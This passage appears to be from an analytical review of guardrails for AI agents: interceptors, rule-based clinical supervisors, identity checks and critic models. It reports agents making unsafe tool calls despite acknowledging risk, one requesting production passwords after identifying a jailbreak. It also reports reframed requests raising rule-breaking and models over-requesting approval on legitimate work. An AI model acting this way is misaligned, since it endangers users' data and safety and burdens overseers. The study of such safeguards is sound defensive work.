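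Of the 400 runs each model had per condition, probably 250 used scenarios that invited an unsafe action and 150 used legitimate requests. This split is inferred from the published rates. A rate of 9.6%, for example, would mean 38.4 unsafe runs out of 400, but all sixteen rates for individual models are multiples of 0.4%, which is what 250 cases would produce. The rates for each kind of work fit 50 cases per model, which again totals 250, and the completion and false-positive rates fit the other 150. Someone could check the split against the dataset that Verma and colleagues have released.

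The significance test also suggests that each condition had closer to 1,000 scored runs than 1,600. Verma and colleagues report a p-value of 0.007 for the overall fall from 10.6% to 7.1%, so if the interceptor did nothing, about seven in a thousand such experiments would show a gap at least this large. The p-value would be about 0.0005 with 1,600 scored runs per condition, but close to the reported figure with 1,000.

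On these inferred counts, the overall effect is fairly secure, but most of the effects on single models are not.

| Model | Unsafe without guardrail | Unsafe with plan revision | Approximate p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 20 of 250 | 11 of 250 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5.3 | 42 of 250 | 35 of 250 | 0.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20 of 250 | 15 of 250 | 0.38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24 of 250 | 10 of 250 | 0.01 |

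Only Gemini's improvement is significant at the 0.05 level. These p-values treat the runs in each condition as independent, and a scenario-by-scenario comparison might detect more. The difference between Gemini's 58% reduction and GPT-5.3's 17% could be chance (p ≈ 0.10), so it is only weak evidence that the interceptor was worse at catching GPT-5.3's unsafe actions. The evidence that GPT-5.3 had a higher base rate of unsafe actions than GPT-5.2 is much stronger (p ≈ 0.003).

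If 250 of the 400 scenarios did invite an unsafe action, the test also had a far higher share of risky tasks than most ordinary work. If only one task in a hundred invited an unsafe action, and the pre-action check performed as it did in the test, then over 10,000 tasks it would prevent about three unsafe actions and wrongly block over 200 legitimate ones.

In a larger experiment, the benefit did rise with the base rate. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested six models in scenarios where a user tries to extract protected data, and used fixed rules to block forbidden calls and remove personal details from tool outputs. Under neutral instructions, the rules cut leaks of personal data by 6 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which leaked least, and by 31 points for GLM-4.7, which leaked most. The rules had no detectable effect on how often any model attempted a forbidden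 call, so switching them off would bring the leaks back.

### Why the text check helped only Claude

The text check reduced Claude's rate of unsafe actions from 8.0% to 2.4%, or from about 20 actions to 6. This was a larger reduction than either version of the pre-action check achieved for Claude. The text check prevented about two unsafe actions for GPT-5.2, two for Gemini and seven for GPT-5.3.

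Verma and colleagues attribute this to Claude's strong tendency to refuse. They argue that when Claude refuses in text, it also tends not to make the tool call, so its text is a good guide to its actions. But a run in which Claude refuses and makes no call is safe without a check. Those refusals help explain why the base rate was no higher than 8.0%, but they can't explain a further fall. The check helps only when Claude proposes an unsafe call alongside text that leads the check to block it.

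In the 1,600 runs without a guardrail, Verma and colleagues found only one case in which a model refused in words while making an unsafe call. Claude declined to let every user read a file of system passwords, then called the tool with a slightly stricter but still inappropriate setting.

A more likely explanation is that Claude's text often mentioned the risk before the call went ahead. Cartagena and Teixeira sorted failures by keyword and found that in 222 of 254 forbidden runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier version, the model acknowledged a risk and then acted anyway. In one run, the model identified a jailbreak attempt in its reasoning, then concluded that it could proceed and "let the access controls handle whether the user has permission". It then requested four production passwords and keys. A checker can flag text like this. DeepSeek-V3.2 most often failed by complying without any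 objection, which leaves a text check much less to flag.

Chance may also have contributed to the fall for Claude. Its p-value is about 0.005 on the inferred counts, but it is the most striking of twelve comparisons between a guardrail and no guardrail, and selecting the most striking result often exaggerates the effect.

### Safe text and unsafe actions

Verma and colleagues rated 9.4% of GPT-5.3's written answers as inadequate, against 17.0% of GPT-5.2's. But when the models had tools, GPT-5.3 took unsafe actions twice as often as GPT-5.2. Although GPT-5.2 has no written-answer scores for programming or customer support, GPT-5.3 did better in all four subjects where both have scores, so the missing data don't explain the reversal.

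The two tests measure different things, which is part of the explanation. The text score combines eight qualities, including safety, fairness, transparency and helpfulness. Only 0.9% of all answers failed on safety, so a better overall score is weak evidence that a model will refuse a dangerous request. Verma and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.3, which OpenAI designed for programming agents, is more likely to call tools of any kind. They don't test this directly, but other studies make it plausible.

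In Cartagena and Teixeira's experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs under neutral instructions, while the other five models did so in 21 to 33%. Claude made no tool calls in 74% of its runs. Among runs with at least one call, all six models avoided forbidden ones only 11 to 24% of the time. Claude's low base rate of forbidden calls therefore came mostly from runs in which it made no calls. Making no calls still protects data, but the base rate may rise if a developer rewrites the instructions to make such an agent more active.

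*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) found that Command R 7B, a small model from Cohere, had the lowest rate of unsafe calls among the five models tested. But it called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. On harmless requests it used tools 40% of the time, compared with 83% for Llama-3.1-70B.

Refusal rates in chat measure text safety better than a mixed quality score does, but they too are a poor guide to actions. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) gave eight open-weight models the same harmful requests in chat and with tools. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-12B both refused about 94% of the requests in chat. When told to act through tools, Gemma still refused 78%, while Llama refused 10%. Much of the change appeared as soon as the models could see the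 relevant tools, even when they were told to answer in ordinary prose. The study detected compliance differently in chat and with tools, which may explain some of the gap between the two settings but hardly explains the difference between these two models.

Gupta and colleagues looked only at harmful requests that a model had refused in chat, then tested matching requests with tools available. The share that led to an unsafe call ranged from 10% for Command R to 52% for Qwen3-14B. Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-70B had nearly identical refusal rates in chat, at 75% and 76%, but only 23% of the matching requests led to an unsafe call with Llama. A developer comparing the two on chat safety would have seen almost no difference, but would have needed an interceptor far more with Qwen3-14B.

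The wording of a request can matter as much as the model. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) asked two older models to make bank transfers under a limit of $1,000. On plain requests, Llama 3.1 70B broke the rules 63% of the time and Mistral 7B never did. When the request described the transfer as an internal adjustment, Llama's rate rose to 85% and Mistral's to 76%. Testing only the plain requests would have suggested that Mistral needed no interceptor.

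Verma and colleagues saw a refusal and an unsafe call together in only one of 1,600 runs, which seems to conflict with these results. Most of the difference comes from what each study counts. Gupta and colleagues compare two separate conversations, one with tools and one without, while Verma and colleagues look for a contradiction within one run. But Cartagena and Teixeira also looked within single runs and found many contradictions. When the instructions encouraged tool use, 211 of GPT-5.2's 266 refusals accompanied a forbidden call.

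Verma and colleagues suggest that newer models may have closed this gap, but GPT-5.2 was in both studies. Differences in scenarios, instructions and scoring are more likely to explain the different results. Cartagena and Teixeira score the last thing the model writes after its tool calls end, so an agent that fetches private records and then declines to share them counts as a contradiction. In a real system, the agent would already have accessed the records.

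One possible fix is to train models to refuse more firmly in text. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) reports that in a small pilot with open-weight models, this training sometimes carried over to tool calls. It did so in three combinations of model and training method, which kept 95 to 99% of harmless calls. Granite-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B instead stopped calling the tool on harmless requests, and Qwen2.5-7B got stuck repeating fragments of tool calls.

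### Opposite failures under one instruction

Models can also fail in opposite directions. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) gave three models from different companies the same instruction to seek approval before any dangerous action. Each model then judged 150 computer operations, five times each.

OpenAI's gpt-6-astra never refused an operation outright, and Jing reports that it permitted every dangerous one. Jing counts a request for confirmation as permission, assuming that an agent working alone will approve its own request. Across all operations, including harmless ones, the model allowed 67.3% and asked for confirmation on 32.7%. A person answering those requests might have stopped some of the dangerous operations.

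The other two models requested approval too often on legitimate operations, at rates of 62.7% for deepseek-v4.1-flash and 28.0% for claude-opus-5. Another layer of approval prompts would make that worse, and might wear people down as it did the Claude Code testers. When gpt-6-astra runs unattended, a mechanism that stops the operation itself is more urgent.

Asking so often did not make the two cautious models much safer by Jing's measure. Of 59 disguised dangerous operations, claude-opus-5 let through 53, deepseek-v4.1-flash 56 and gpt-6-astra all 59, again counting questions as permission. The models differed more in how they treated harmless work. Repeated runs of the same case agreed only 49 to 71% of the time, so a single run would be a poor basis for choosing a mitigation.

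Jing proposes a rule-based gate, like those for the airline agent, combined with an operating-system sandbox that limits what any command can touch. Together they cut the success rate of disguised attacks from 98.3% to 7.7% in a test that partly simulated the sandbox. Jing tested the gate on a fixed list of operations rather than on operations the three models had proposed, so the result is evidence about the capture rate but doesn't show how often each model would propose something the gate would need to stop.

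## A rule-based supervisor for clinical models

Fixed rules can also check a model's medical advice before it reaches a patient. In *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk*, Wu, Nagori and Kamaleswaran (2026) applied the same rule-based supervisor to five models. When a clinician took over the answers the supervisor withheld, few violations got through for any model. But the supervisor withheld about one in 200 of Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers and nearly four in five of Qwen 2.5 7B's. Without a clinician, almost no violations got through for Claude, but the supervisor's basic version did little to reduce Qwen's.

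The other three models were Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, Google's Gemma 4 E4B and the medical model Meditron 7B. Several of the five were already old by 2026. Each model answered two sets of 200 scenarios, one synthetic and one that Wu and colleagues built from real hospital records. GPT-5.2 wrote the synthetic scenarios as variations on expert-written cases covering eight kinds of harm, such as missing an emergency, recommending an unsafe drug or following an instruction planted by an attacker.

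### Five gates and a repair step

Along with each answer, the model fills in a safety card, a structured form with seven fields. The model uses it to declare what kind of action it is taking, how confident it is, what information is missing, whether it recommends escalation, what risks it sees, which tools it used and which patient identifier it used with them. The supervisor then passes the answer and the card through five gates:

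1. The schema gate checks that the card is well formed and has all seven fields.
2. The authority gate keeps the model within its role. It forbids diagnoses and treatment recommendations in messages to patients. If the model recommends escalation, the answer must contain one of 14 phrases that tell the patient to seek care. The gate also compares the answer with the declared action, so an answer labelled as general education fails if it gives a specific drug dose.
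3. The completeness gate covers missing and uncertain information. For example, the model may not recommend treatment while its card lists missing information, and it must ask for clarification or escalate when the facts contradict each other.
4. The tool gate checks that the patient identifier in any tool call matches the patient in the current session. It also requires at least one piece of evidence from a tool behind any diagnosis or treatment recommendation.
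5. The metamorphic gate compares the model's answers to two versions of the same scenario. Taking information away, for instance, should not make the answer more specific. This gate works only when a second version exists.

The supervisor immediately blocks an answer with a mismatched patient identifier and allows no second try, because an action on the wrong patient may be irreversible. For most other violations, it starts a repair step that lists the broken rules and prompts the model for a new answer. If the answer still breaks a rule after two repairs, the supervisor escalates the case.

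Wu and colleagues tested the supervisor under two protocols. With handoff, a fixed message such as "Please consult your healthcare provider" replaces every blocked or escalated answer, and in a hospital a clinician would then take the case. Without handoff, no clinician is available, and the user receives the model's last answer even if the supervisor has flagged it. They used the second protocol to measure how well each model repairs its own answers and do not propose it for hospital use.

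The model fills in the card itself, so its oversights can get past the gates. If it doesn't notice that a test result is missing, the card will list nothing as missing and the completeness gate won't trigger.

### Violations and workload with a clinician available

In the table below, the first figure in each pair is for the synthetic set and the second is for the set based on hospital records. The last two columns are for the supervisor with repair and handoff.

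| Model | Violations without supervisor | Violations reaching the user | Answers delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 65.0% / 69.5% | 3.0% / 3.5% | 21.5% / 39.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.5% / 72.5% | 1.0% / 1.0% | 65.5% / 65.0% |
| Meditron 7B | 24.0% / 19.5% | 3.0% / 0.0% | 88.5% / 84.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.0% / 16.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 99.5% / 98.5% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 6.5% / 14.0% | 1.0% / 0.0% | 99.0% / 99.5% |

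The base rates differ about tenfold on the synthetic set and fivefold on the other. They measure how often a model breaks a rule, though, which doesn't always mean it gave bad advice. On the synthetic set, 88 of Qwen's 200 cards had formatting errors. An answer also counts as a violation if it urges a patient to get help but uses none of the 14 listed phrases. Wu and colleagues calibrated the gates on GPT-5.2's output, so the rules may also suit some models' output better than others'.

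The rates also depend on the kind of case and the type of tools. Meditron broke a rule in 88% of the synthetic scenarios designed to provoke invented clinical information, but in only 24% of the matching scenarios from hospital records. Each figure comes from just 25 scenarios, but the gap is too large to put down to chance. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* found that GPT-5, working in a simulated medical-records system, broke at least one enforceable rule in 39% of ordinary tasks when it wrote its own requests to the server, and in 23% when it had a purpose-built tool for each operation.

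With handoff, no model's residual rate exceeded 4.0% in any version of the supervisor, although the abstract gives a looser limit of 6%. The rates are low largely because the same rules decide which answers to withhold and which count as violations. The share of answers delivered is more informative, since a clinician has to handle every withheld answer.

Suppose a service handles 1,000 requests a day and the models perform as they did on the synthetic set. Clinicians would have to take over about 785 cases with Qwen and 5 with Claude. At two minutes a case, that is about 26 hours of work a day with Qwen and ten minutes with Claude. Wu and colleagues suggest that a service can tolerate handing over 20 to 30% of its answers if it has the staff. Llama is somewhat above that range at about 35%, and Qwen is far above it at 61 to 79%.

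For the online shop's reliable model, the interceptor's main drawback was that it blocked good actions. With an unreliable model, a supervisor creates extra work even if it is right every time it withholds an answer, because someone has to deal with each case. That workload grows with the base rate unless the model can repair its own mistakes.

### What happens without a clinician

Wu and colleagues also tested two other versions of the supervisor. One blocks without trying to repair the answer, and the other adds structured recovery, a set of prompts that guide the model towards a correctly formatted answer. The next table shows the share of answers that reached the user with a violation when there was no handoff, again with the synthetic set first.

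| Model | Blocking only | Repair | Repair with structured recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 82.0% / 64.0% | 79.5% / 61.0% | 49.5% / 44.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.5% / 42.5% | 34.5% / 36.0% | 35.0% / 36.0% |
| Meditron 7B | 24.0% / 19.5% | 13.0% / 16.0% | 20.5% / 15.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.0% / 7.5% | 0.0% / 1.5% | 0.5% / 3.5% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 12.5% / 5.0% | 2.0% / 1.0% | 1.0% / 0.5% |

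With structured recovery, residual rates therefore ran from about 0% to 50%. With ordinary repair, Qwen's reached nearly 80%.

In the first column, which shows blocking without handoff, a "blocked" answer still goes to the user unchanged, so each model's rate should match its unsupervised rate. Meditron's does, but Llama's rate on the hospital-record set was 42.5% with blocking and 72.5% without the supervisor, while Qwen's rate on the synthetic set was 82.0% with blocking and 65.0% without. Chance can't plausibly explain gaps this large, so something besides the gates must have differed between the runs, perhaps the instructions to the model. The drop from the first column to the second is therefore the fairest estimate of what repair achieved. On the synthetic set, that drop is 15 points for Claude, about 11 each for Llama, Meditron and Gemma, and 2.5 for Qwen.

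Structured recovery clearly helped only Qwen. With handoff, it raised the share of Qwen's answers that were delivered from 21.5% to 51.5% on the synthetic set and from 39% to 56% on the other set. For Meditron, it lowered that share from 88.5% to 81.0% on the synthetic set. Wu and colleagues recommend structured recovery as the standard configuration, but a hospital using one of the other models might do better without it.

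### Why some failures resist repair

Llama and Qwen broke the rules about equally often without the supervisor, but, with ordinary repair and no clinician, Qwen's residual rate on the synthetic set was more than twice Llama's. The difference comes from what happened to the answers the supervisor flagged. Wu and colleagues define the repair conversion rate as the share of repair attempts that end in an answer the supervisor allows.

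| Model | Answers blocked, of 200 | Repairs attempted | Repair conversion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60 / 64 | 103 / 64 | 4.9% / 9.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69 / 70 | 22 / 16 | 95.5% / 75.0% |
| Meditron 7B | 0 / 0 | 48 / 39 | 43.8% / 17.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 / 0 | 22 / 17 | 95.5% / 82.4% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0 / 0 | 24 / 8 | 87.5% / 87.5% |

These counts nearly determine the residual rate without a clinician. If the supervisor blocks a share *k* of answers and sends a share *r* for repair, and a share *v* of the repairs succeed, then:

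residual rate without handoff ≈ *k* + *r* × (1 − *v*)

For Qwen on the hospital-record set, the supervisor blocked 64 answers, and 58 of the 64 repairs failed. Adding the two counts gives 122 of 200, or 61%, the rate Wu and colleagues report. The formula comes within one percentage point of the reported rate for all five models on both sets. With handoff, the same share of answers goes to clinicians, so it moves these failures to people without making them less common.

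Wu and colleagues attribute Qwen's low conversion rate to its malformed cards. The repair step must be able to read a card to tell the model what to change. If the card is well formed and the only problem is that the answer oversteps the model's role, the supervisor can give a specific correction, which Claude, Gemma and Llama usually followed.

This explanation is probably right for the synthetic set, where malformed cards were Qwen's most common violation. It is less convincing for the other set, where Qwen produced only 33 malformed cards but broke authority rules 105 times, and still fewer than one repair in ten succeeded. Qwen may be bad at acting on corrections, as gpt-4o-mini sometimes was with the airline gates. Meditron also had trouble with repairs despite having no malformed cards. It had none only because Wu and colleagues wrote code to extract a card from its answers, since it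 couldn't reliably produce one itself.

Conversion alone doesn't predict the residual rate either, although Wu and colleagues conclude that the models rank in the same order on both. On the synthetic set, Llama's repairs succeeded as often as Claude's, yet over a third of Llama's answers would have reached the user with a violation if no clinician were available. This is because the supervisor blocked 69 of Llama's answers without letting the model repair them. Meditron's repairs succeeded far less often, but its residual rate was lower because it had fewer violations to begin with and none led to a block.

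A developer therefore needs to know which rules a model breaks as well as how often. A better prompt or training might reduce Qwen's formatting errors, while Llama's main problem was the patient identifier.

### Fine-tuning can change the base rate

Hospitals and companies often fine-tune open-weight models, training them further on their own examples. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 1,920 clinical scenarios with correctly completed safety cards, then measured how often it broke the rules without the supervisor. They later added 400 examples that taught the card's format.

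| Violations without supervisor | Before | After fine-tuning | After adding format examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 unseen scenarios from the same benchmark | 23.8% | 40.8% | 7.1% |
| PatientSafetyBench, 400 scenarios | 42.8% | 56.3% | 1.5% |
| MedAgentBench, 300 tasks | 12.7% | 51.0% | 4.7% |

The first round of training, meant to make the model safer, raised its violation rate by 13 to 38 percentage points. Wu and colleagues traced the increase to malformed cards and found the model's clinical reasoning intact. The format examples then brought all three rates well below their original levels. A base rate measured before either round would have been badly wrong afterwards, even though the model was still nominally Llama 3.1 8B.

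With the supervisor and handoff in place, the rate stayed between 0% and 1.7%. This is good evidence that the gates can contain a sudden rise in formatting errors, and a reason to keep them when a model is due for retraining. But a hospital that tracked only violations reaching users would have seen almost no change. The first sign of trouble would probably have been an increase in cases handed to clinicians.

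On HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 conversations written by physicians, a fine-tuned Llama had a violation rate of 42% without the supervisor, compared with 87% for the original. The supervisor delivered 64.3% of the fine-tuned model's answers and 9.8% of the original's, and no violations reached the user with either model. Answers can still pass every gate and be of little use, since both models scored only 0.02 to 0.07 out of 1 for quality when another model graded their answers against a separate list of criteria.

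### A larger test and a physician's review

Wu and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 70B, a larger version of the same model, on 2,935 scenarios they built from 645 patient encounters at three American hospitals.

| Llama 3.1 70B | With handoff | Without handoff |
|---|---|---|
| No supervisor | 24.9% | 24.9% |
| Blocking only | 0.0% | 8.7% |
| Repair | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| Repair with structured recovery | 0.0% | 4.1% |

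With repair and handoff, the supervisor delivered 98.0% of the 70B model's answers but only about 36% of the 8B model's on the same scenarios. Both models had a residual rate of 0.0% with handoff, but without it the 8B model's rate was about 65%. Someone who compared their residual rates only with handoff would have found the models equally safe and missed that clinicians had to handle roughly thirty times as many cases from the 8B model.

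The large sample makes these figures more precise than those from the 200-scenario sets. They are less precise than figures from 2,935 independent cases would be, because each encounter supplied four or five scenarios on average. The 70B results have the same inconsistency as before, because blocking without handoff should have left the rate at 24.9%. They also give the clearest sign that structured recovery can do harm. It doubled the share of answers withheld, from 2.0% to 4.0%, and without handoff the confidence intervals for the two repair versions don't overlap.

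An emergency physician then reviewed 50 final outputs from the 70B model without knowing the supervisor's verdicts. Thirty were answers the supervisor had allowed. The physician judged 5 of these 30 potentially harmful, and 2 of those 5 catastrophic. The errors included misread laboratory results, a missed acute neurological condition and an inappropriate drug. The gates have no rule against any of these, so their capture rate for such errors is effectively zero.

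Five in 30 is 16.7%, with a 95% confidence interval of 7.3% to 33.6%. Even the low end is a serious rate of harm for a system whose residual violation rate was 0.0%. But the estimate is based on one physician's opinion, and a second reviewer might have disagreed about several cases.

The other 20 outputs were the fixed messages telling the user to consult a clinician. The physician rated none of them harmful but marked every one as missing critical information. The supervisor's false-block rate is unknown because the physician didn't see the answers these messages replaced and so couldn't judge how many of those answers were fine.

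A second language model might catch some of the errors that fixed rules miss. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) compares a rule-based checker with six open-weight models acting as judges, using 416 errors planted in records of agents working in a simulated medical-records system. The rules caught none of the 60 wrong medical codes, while the judges caught 95% on average. Across all errors, the rules caught 71%, a majority vote of the judges caught 87%, and the two together caught 97%. However, most of the planted errors were simpler than a missed neurological condition, so these figures may overstate how much a judge would have helped the 70B model.

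False alarms would still be a problem with an agent whose runs are rarely faulty. Ghafouri calculates that 63% of the best judge's warnings would be right if 5% of an agent's runs were faulty, but only 25% would be right if 1% were faulty.

### Records from the wrong patient

The patient-identifier rule is the only one of Wu and colleagues' rules that leads directly to a block, so the blocked answers in the repair test show how often each model broke it. Llama 8B broke it in about 35% of answers and Qwen in 30 to 32%, while the other three models never did. In some of these mismatches, the model may have filled in the card incorrectly without opening the wrong record. Even so, the identity check affected only two of the five models in this test.

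A model can also fail to notice an identity error that someone else has made. Klang and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Agents Don't Care*, tested this with six models and 1.2 million tool calls. They gave agents batches of ten emergency-department records from one patient and told them to copy the diagnosis code from each visit into the patient's chart. The agents could write "UNKNOWN" if they were unsure, or leave the entry out. In some batches, the researchers had tampered with one visit by replacing its whole header with another patient's, changing one digit of the medical record number, or altering the patient's age.

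| Tampering detected | Another patient's header | One digit of record number | Altered age |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 17.4% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 4.4% | under 1% | under 1% |
| GPT-5-chat | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5-chat left out 12.6% of its responses, which may have kept some wrong entries out of charts, but it never identified a mismatch. The other three models rarely left out responses.

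A few lines of code that compare the record number on the visit with the one on the chart would catch every one-digit change, whichever model the agent uses. This check would raise detection of that error by almost the same amount for all three models in the table, because none of them detected more than 1% of cases. For swapped headers, it would raise detection by about 83 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 100 for GPT-5-chat. The check would miss an altered age, because the record number still matches, so the code would also have to compare the age with the patient's date of birth. Gorenshtein, Shihada and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Clinical Neurology*, also recommend fixed checks on patient identifiers, and warn that an agent might otherwise apply a stroke protocol to the wrong patient. Klang is a co-author, so this is not independent support.

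The two studies suggest that models differ greatly in how often they introduce identity errors but are all poor at noticing existing ones. The agents may have missed existing errors partly because they had a different job. When Ghafouri asked separate models to look for mistakes, they caught 98% of wrong-patient errors on average, and the rule-based checker caught all 60. The errors in that study were calls that used another patient's number, which are probably easier to spot than a single changed digit.

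Klang and colleagues planted the mismatches, so their figures don't show how often mismatches occur in hospital records. If one visit in 10,000 had the wrong record number and the agent never noticed, the check would prevent about 100 wrong entries per million visits. It would prevent almost as many with GPT-4.1-nano, so for this error a hospital would learn more from counting mismatches in its own records than from comparing these models.

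## A critic that interrupts agents mid-task

Most of the mitigations so far check a single answer or tool call against rules. A critic is a second model that monitors an agent as it works, estimates how likely the whole task is to fail, and interrupts if its estimate is high. Vasudev and colleagues at the company Writer built a critic that distinguished failing runs from successful ones very well in an offline test. When it interrupted agents answering factual questions, one model's success rate fell by more than 25 percentage points, while another's barely changed.

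### How the critic works

The critic is a fine-tuned version of Alibaba's 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. It was trained on 7,636 steps from agents' runs, each labelled with whether the run eventually succeeded. On unseen tasks, its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) was 0.94. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen failing case than to a randomly chosen successful one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

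The critic interrupts when it puts the risk of failure above 60%. Vasudev and colleagues tried two kinds of interruption:

- Rollback undoes the agent's last action, restores the environment and lets the agent try again.
- A warning leaves the action in place but adds a message that the critic predicts failure and that the agent should reconsider.

They tested each kind with the critic's raw risk scores and with scores calibrated to match observed failure rates more closely, for four variants in total. The agent could take 15 actions per task, and the critic could interrupt up to three times.

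The agents ran on Qwen-3-8B, GLM-4.7 and MiniMax-M2.1, all from early 2026 or before. They worked on 100 questions from HotPotQA (which require combining facts from several sources), 30 general assistant tasks from GAIA, and 202 household chores in ALFWorld (a text simulation). In most conditions, each model attempted every task three times.

### Recovered and disrupted runs

Running the same *N* tasks with and without the critic gives four possible outcomes.

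| | Fails with critic | Succeeds with critic |
|---|---|---|
| Fails without critic | *A* | *C* (recovered) |
| Succeeds without critic | *B* (disrupted) | *D* |

The critic adds *C* successes and removes *B*. Three rates describe the table:

- failure rate without the critic: *p* = (*A* + *C*) / *N*
- recovery rate: *r* = *C* / (*A* + *C*)
- disruption rate: *d* = *B* / (*B* + *D*)

It follows that *C* = *N* × *p* × *r* and *B* = *N* × (1 − *p*) × *d*. Subtracting *B* from *C* and dividing by *N* gives:

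change in success rate = *p* × *r* − (1 − *p*) × *d*

The critic therefore helps only if *p* × *r* is larger than (1 − *p*) × *d*, which rearranges to:

*p* > *d* / (*r* + *d*)

The online shop's break-even point had the same form, with the capture rate in place of *r* and the false-block rate in place of *d*.

*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) derives the same formula for any extra model call that revises an earlier result, and notes that the formula is an accounting identity. It holds exactly for the runs that supplied the counts, and becomes a prediction only when someone applies *r* and *d* to new runs.

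The formula also shows why a mitigation can become harmful when a developer switches to a better model. If a model succeeds on 75% of tasks, the recovery rate must be more than 3 times the disruption rate for the mitigation to help. At 95%, it must be more than 19 times as high.

The rates can differ greatly between models. Reitich gave two small models, Llama 3.2 and Mistral, each other's worked solutions to 500 arithmetic problems. After seeing Mistral's solutions, Llama corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but changed 114 of its 419 right answers to wrong ones, so its accuracy fell from 84% to 67%. After seeing Llama's solutions, Mistral corrected 263 of its 327 wrong answers and changed only 10 of its 173 right answers to wrong ones, so its accuracy rose from 35% to 85%.

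For the critic, *p* is the rate of task failure, which measures reliability. The algebra is the same if "failure" means an unsafe action. But an interruption that prevents an unsafe action and leaves the task unfinished counts as a recovery for safety and not for completion. A developer who cares about both therefore needs a separate table for each.

### The household tasks

Vasudev and colleagues first ran a pilot with Qwen-3-8B on 50 ALFWorld tasks. The agent failed about 89% of the time without the critic, the recovery rate was about 12% and the disruption rate about 56%. The threshold is 0.56 / (0.12 + 0.56), or about 82%. Since 89% is above this, the critic should help, and the formula gives the size of the gain:

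0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56 ≈ 0.045, or 4.5 percentage points

The pilot's measured gain with rollback was 4.7 points, close to the formula's result. This doesn't test the formula, because the rates and the gain seem to come from the same runs. The published figures are consistent with 150 runs, of which 134 failed and 16 succeeded without the critic. If the critic recovered 16 of the failed runs and disrupted 9 of the successful ones, the net gain is 7 in 150, or 4.7 points. The disruption rate would then be estimated from only 16 runs, so a pilot of this size may give a poor estimate.

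In the full run on all 202 tasks, the best variant, a warning based on raw scores, raised the success rate by 2.8 points, from 5.8% to 8.6%. Rollback, which had gained 4.7 points in the pilot, gained 2.1 points with raw scores and 1.1 with calibrated ones.

The agent also failed more often in the full run, about 94% of the time. At that failure rate, the formula predicts a gain of about 8 points using the pilot's recovery and disruption rates. But only 7.9% of runs with raw-score rollback succeeded, so the recovery rate was at most about 8.4%. The pilot correctly indicated that the critic would help, but it overestimated the gain.

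Even the 2.8-point gain is uncertain. Its published p-value is 0.014. If that figure is uncorrected, correcting for four variants would raise it to about 0.06. Vasudev and colleagues treat the gain as evidence only of the effect's direction.

### The same critic on three models

The next table shows success without the critic and with the best of the four variants.

| | Qwen-3-8B | GLM-4.7 | MiniMax-M2.1 |
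|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | 57.0% → 54.7% (−2.3) | 70.3% → 70.3% (0.0) | 64.0% → 38.5% (−25.5) |
| GAIA | 18.9% → 14.5% (−4.4) | 34.4% → 31.1% (−3.3) | 46.7% → 16.7% (−30.0) |
| ALFWorld | 5.8% → 8.6% (+2.8) | 14.7% → 15.8% (+1.1) | 16.1% → 16.6% (+0.5) |

No variant improved any model's results on HotPotQA or GAIA. The gains for GLM and MiniMax on ALFWorld are small enough to be chance.

The HotPotQA results are enough to estimate *r* and *d* for each model. Vasudev and colleagues calculated how much calibrated rollback would gain with a perfect critic, which interrupts only runs that would otherwise fail. It disrupts no runs, so its gain equals *p* × *r*. Subtracting the actual change from that gain gives the share of runs the real critic disrupted.

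| HotPotQA, calibrated rollback | Qwen-3-8B | GLM-4.7 | MiniMax-M2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate without critic | 43.0% | 29.7% | 36.0% |
| Runs recovered, of all runs | 7.7% | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| Runs disrupted, of all runs | 10.0% | 6.3% | 29.5% |
| Recovery rate | 18% | 16% | 11% |
| Disruption rate | 18% | 9% | 46% |
| Threshold for the critic to help | 50% | 36% | 81% |
| Change in success, in points | −2.3 | −1.6 | −25.5 |

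MiniMax's collapse is explained by its disruption rate, not its base failure rate, which lies between Qwen's and GLM's. Qwen and GLM were each about seven points below their thresholds, while MiniMax was 45 points below its own.

The number of interruptions explains only part of this. Calibration cut interruptions per task from 2.50 to 0.73 for GLM, but only from 2.78 to 2.71 for MiniMax. With raw scores, however, the critic interrupted GLM nearly as often as MiniMax, yet GLM's success rate under rollback stayed at 70.3% while MiniMax's fell to 38.0%. Interruptions seem to hurt MiniMax's performance much more. The share of its HotPotQA runs that ended without an answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

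In one Qwen run, for example, the agent had to name the star of the sitcom *Roseanne* who was in *Scream 2*. It had the right answer, Laurie Metcalf, at once. But the critic interrupted, the agent began searching, and the search triggered another interruption. The agent ran out of steps without answering. According to Vasudev and colleagues, the agent would otherwise have succeeded within its first two steps in every disrupted run.

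They therefore recommend that a critic never interrupt during those steps. Waiting longer also has drawbacks. When the critic could act only after step 5, Qwen's success on HotPotQA was 53%, still below the 57% without a critic. On ALFWorld, the same delay removed the benefit, leaving success at 4.3% with rollback and 5.8% with a warning.

### Rates from one task may not fit another

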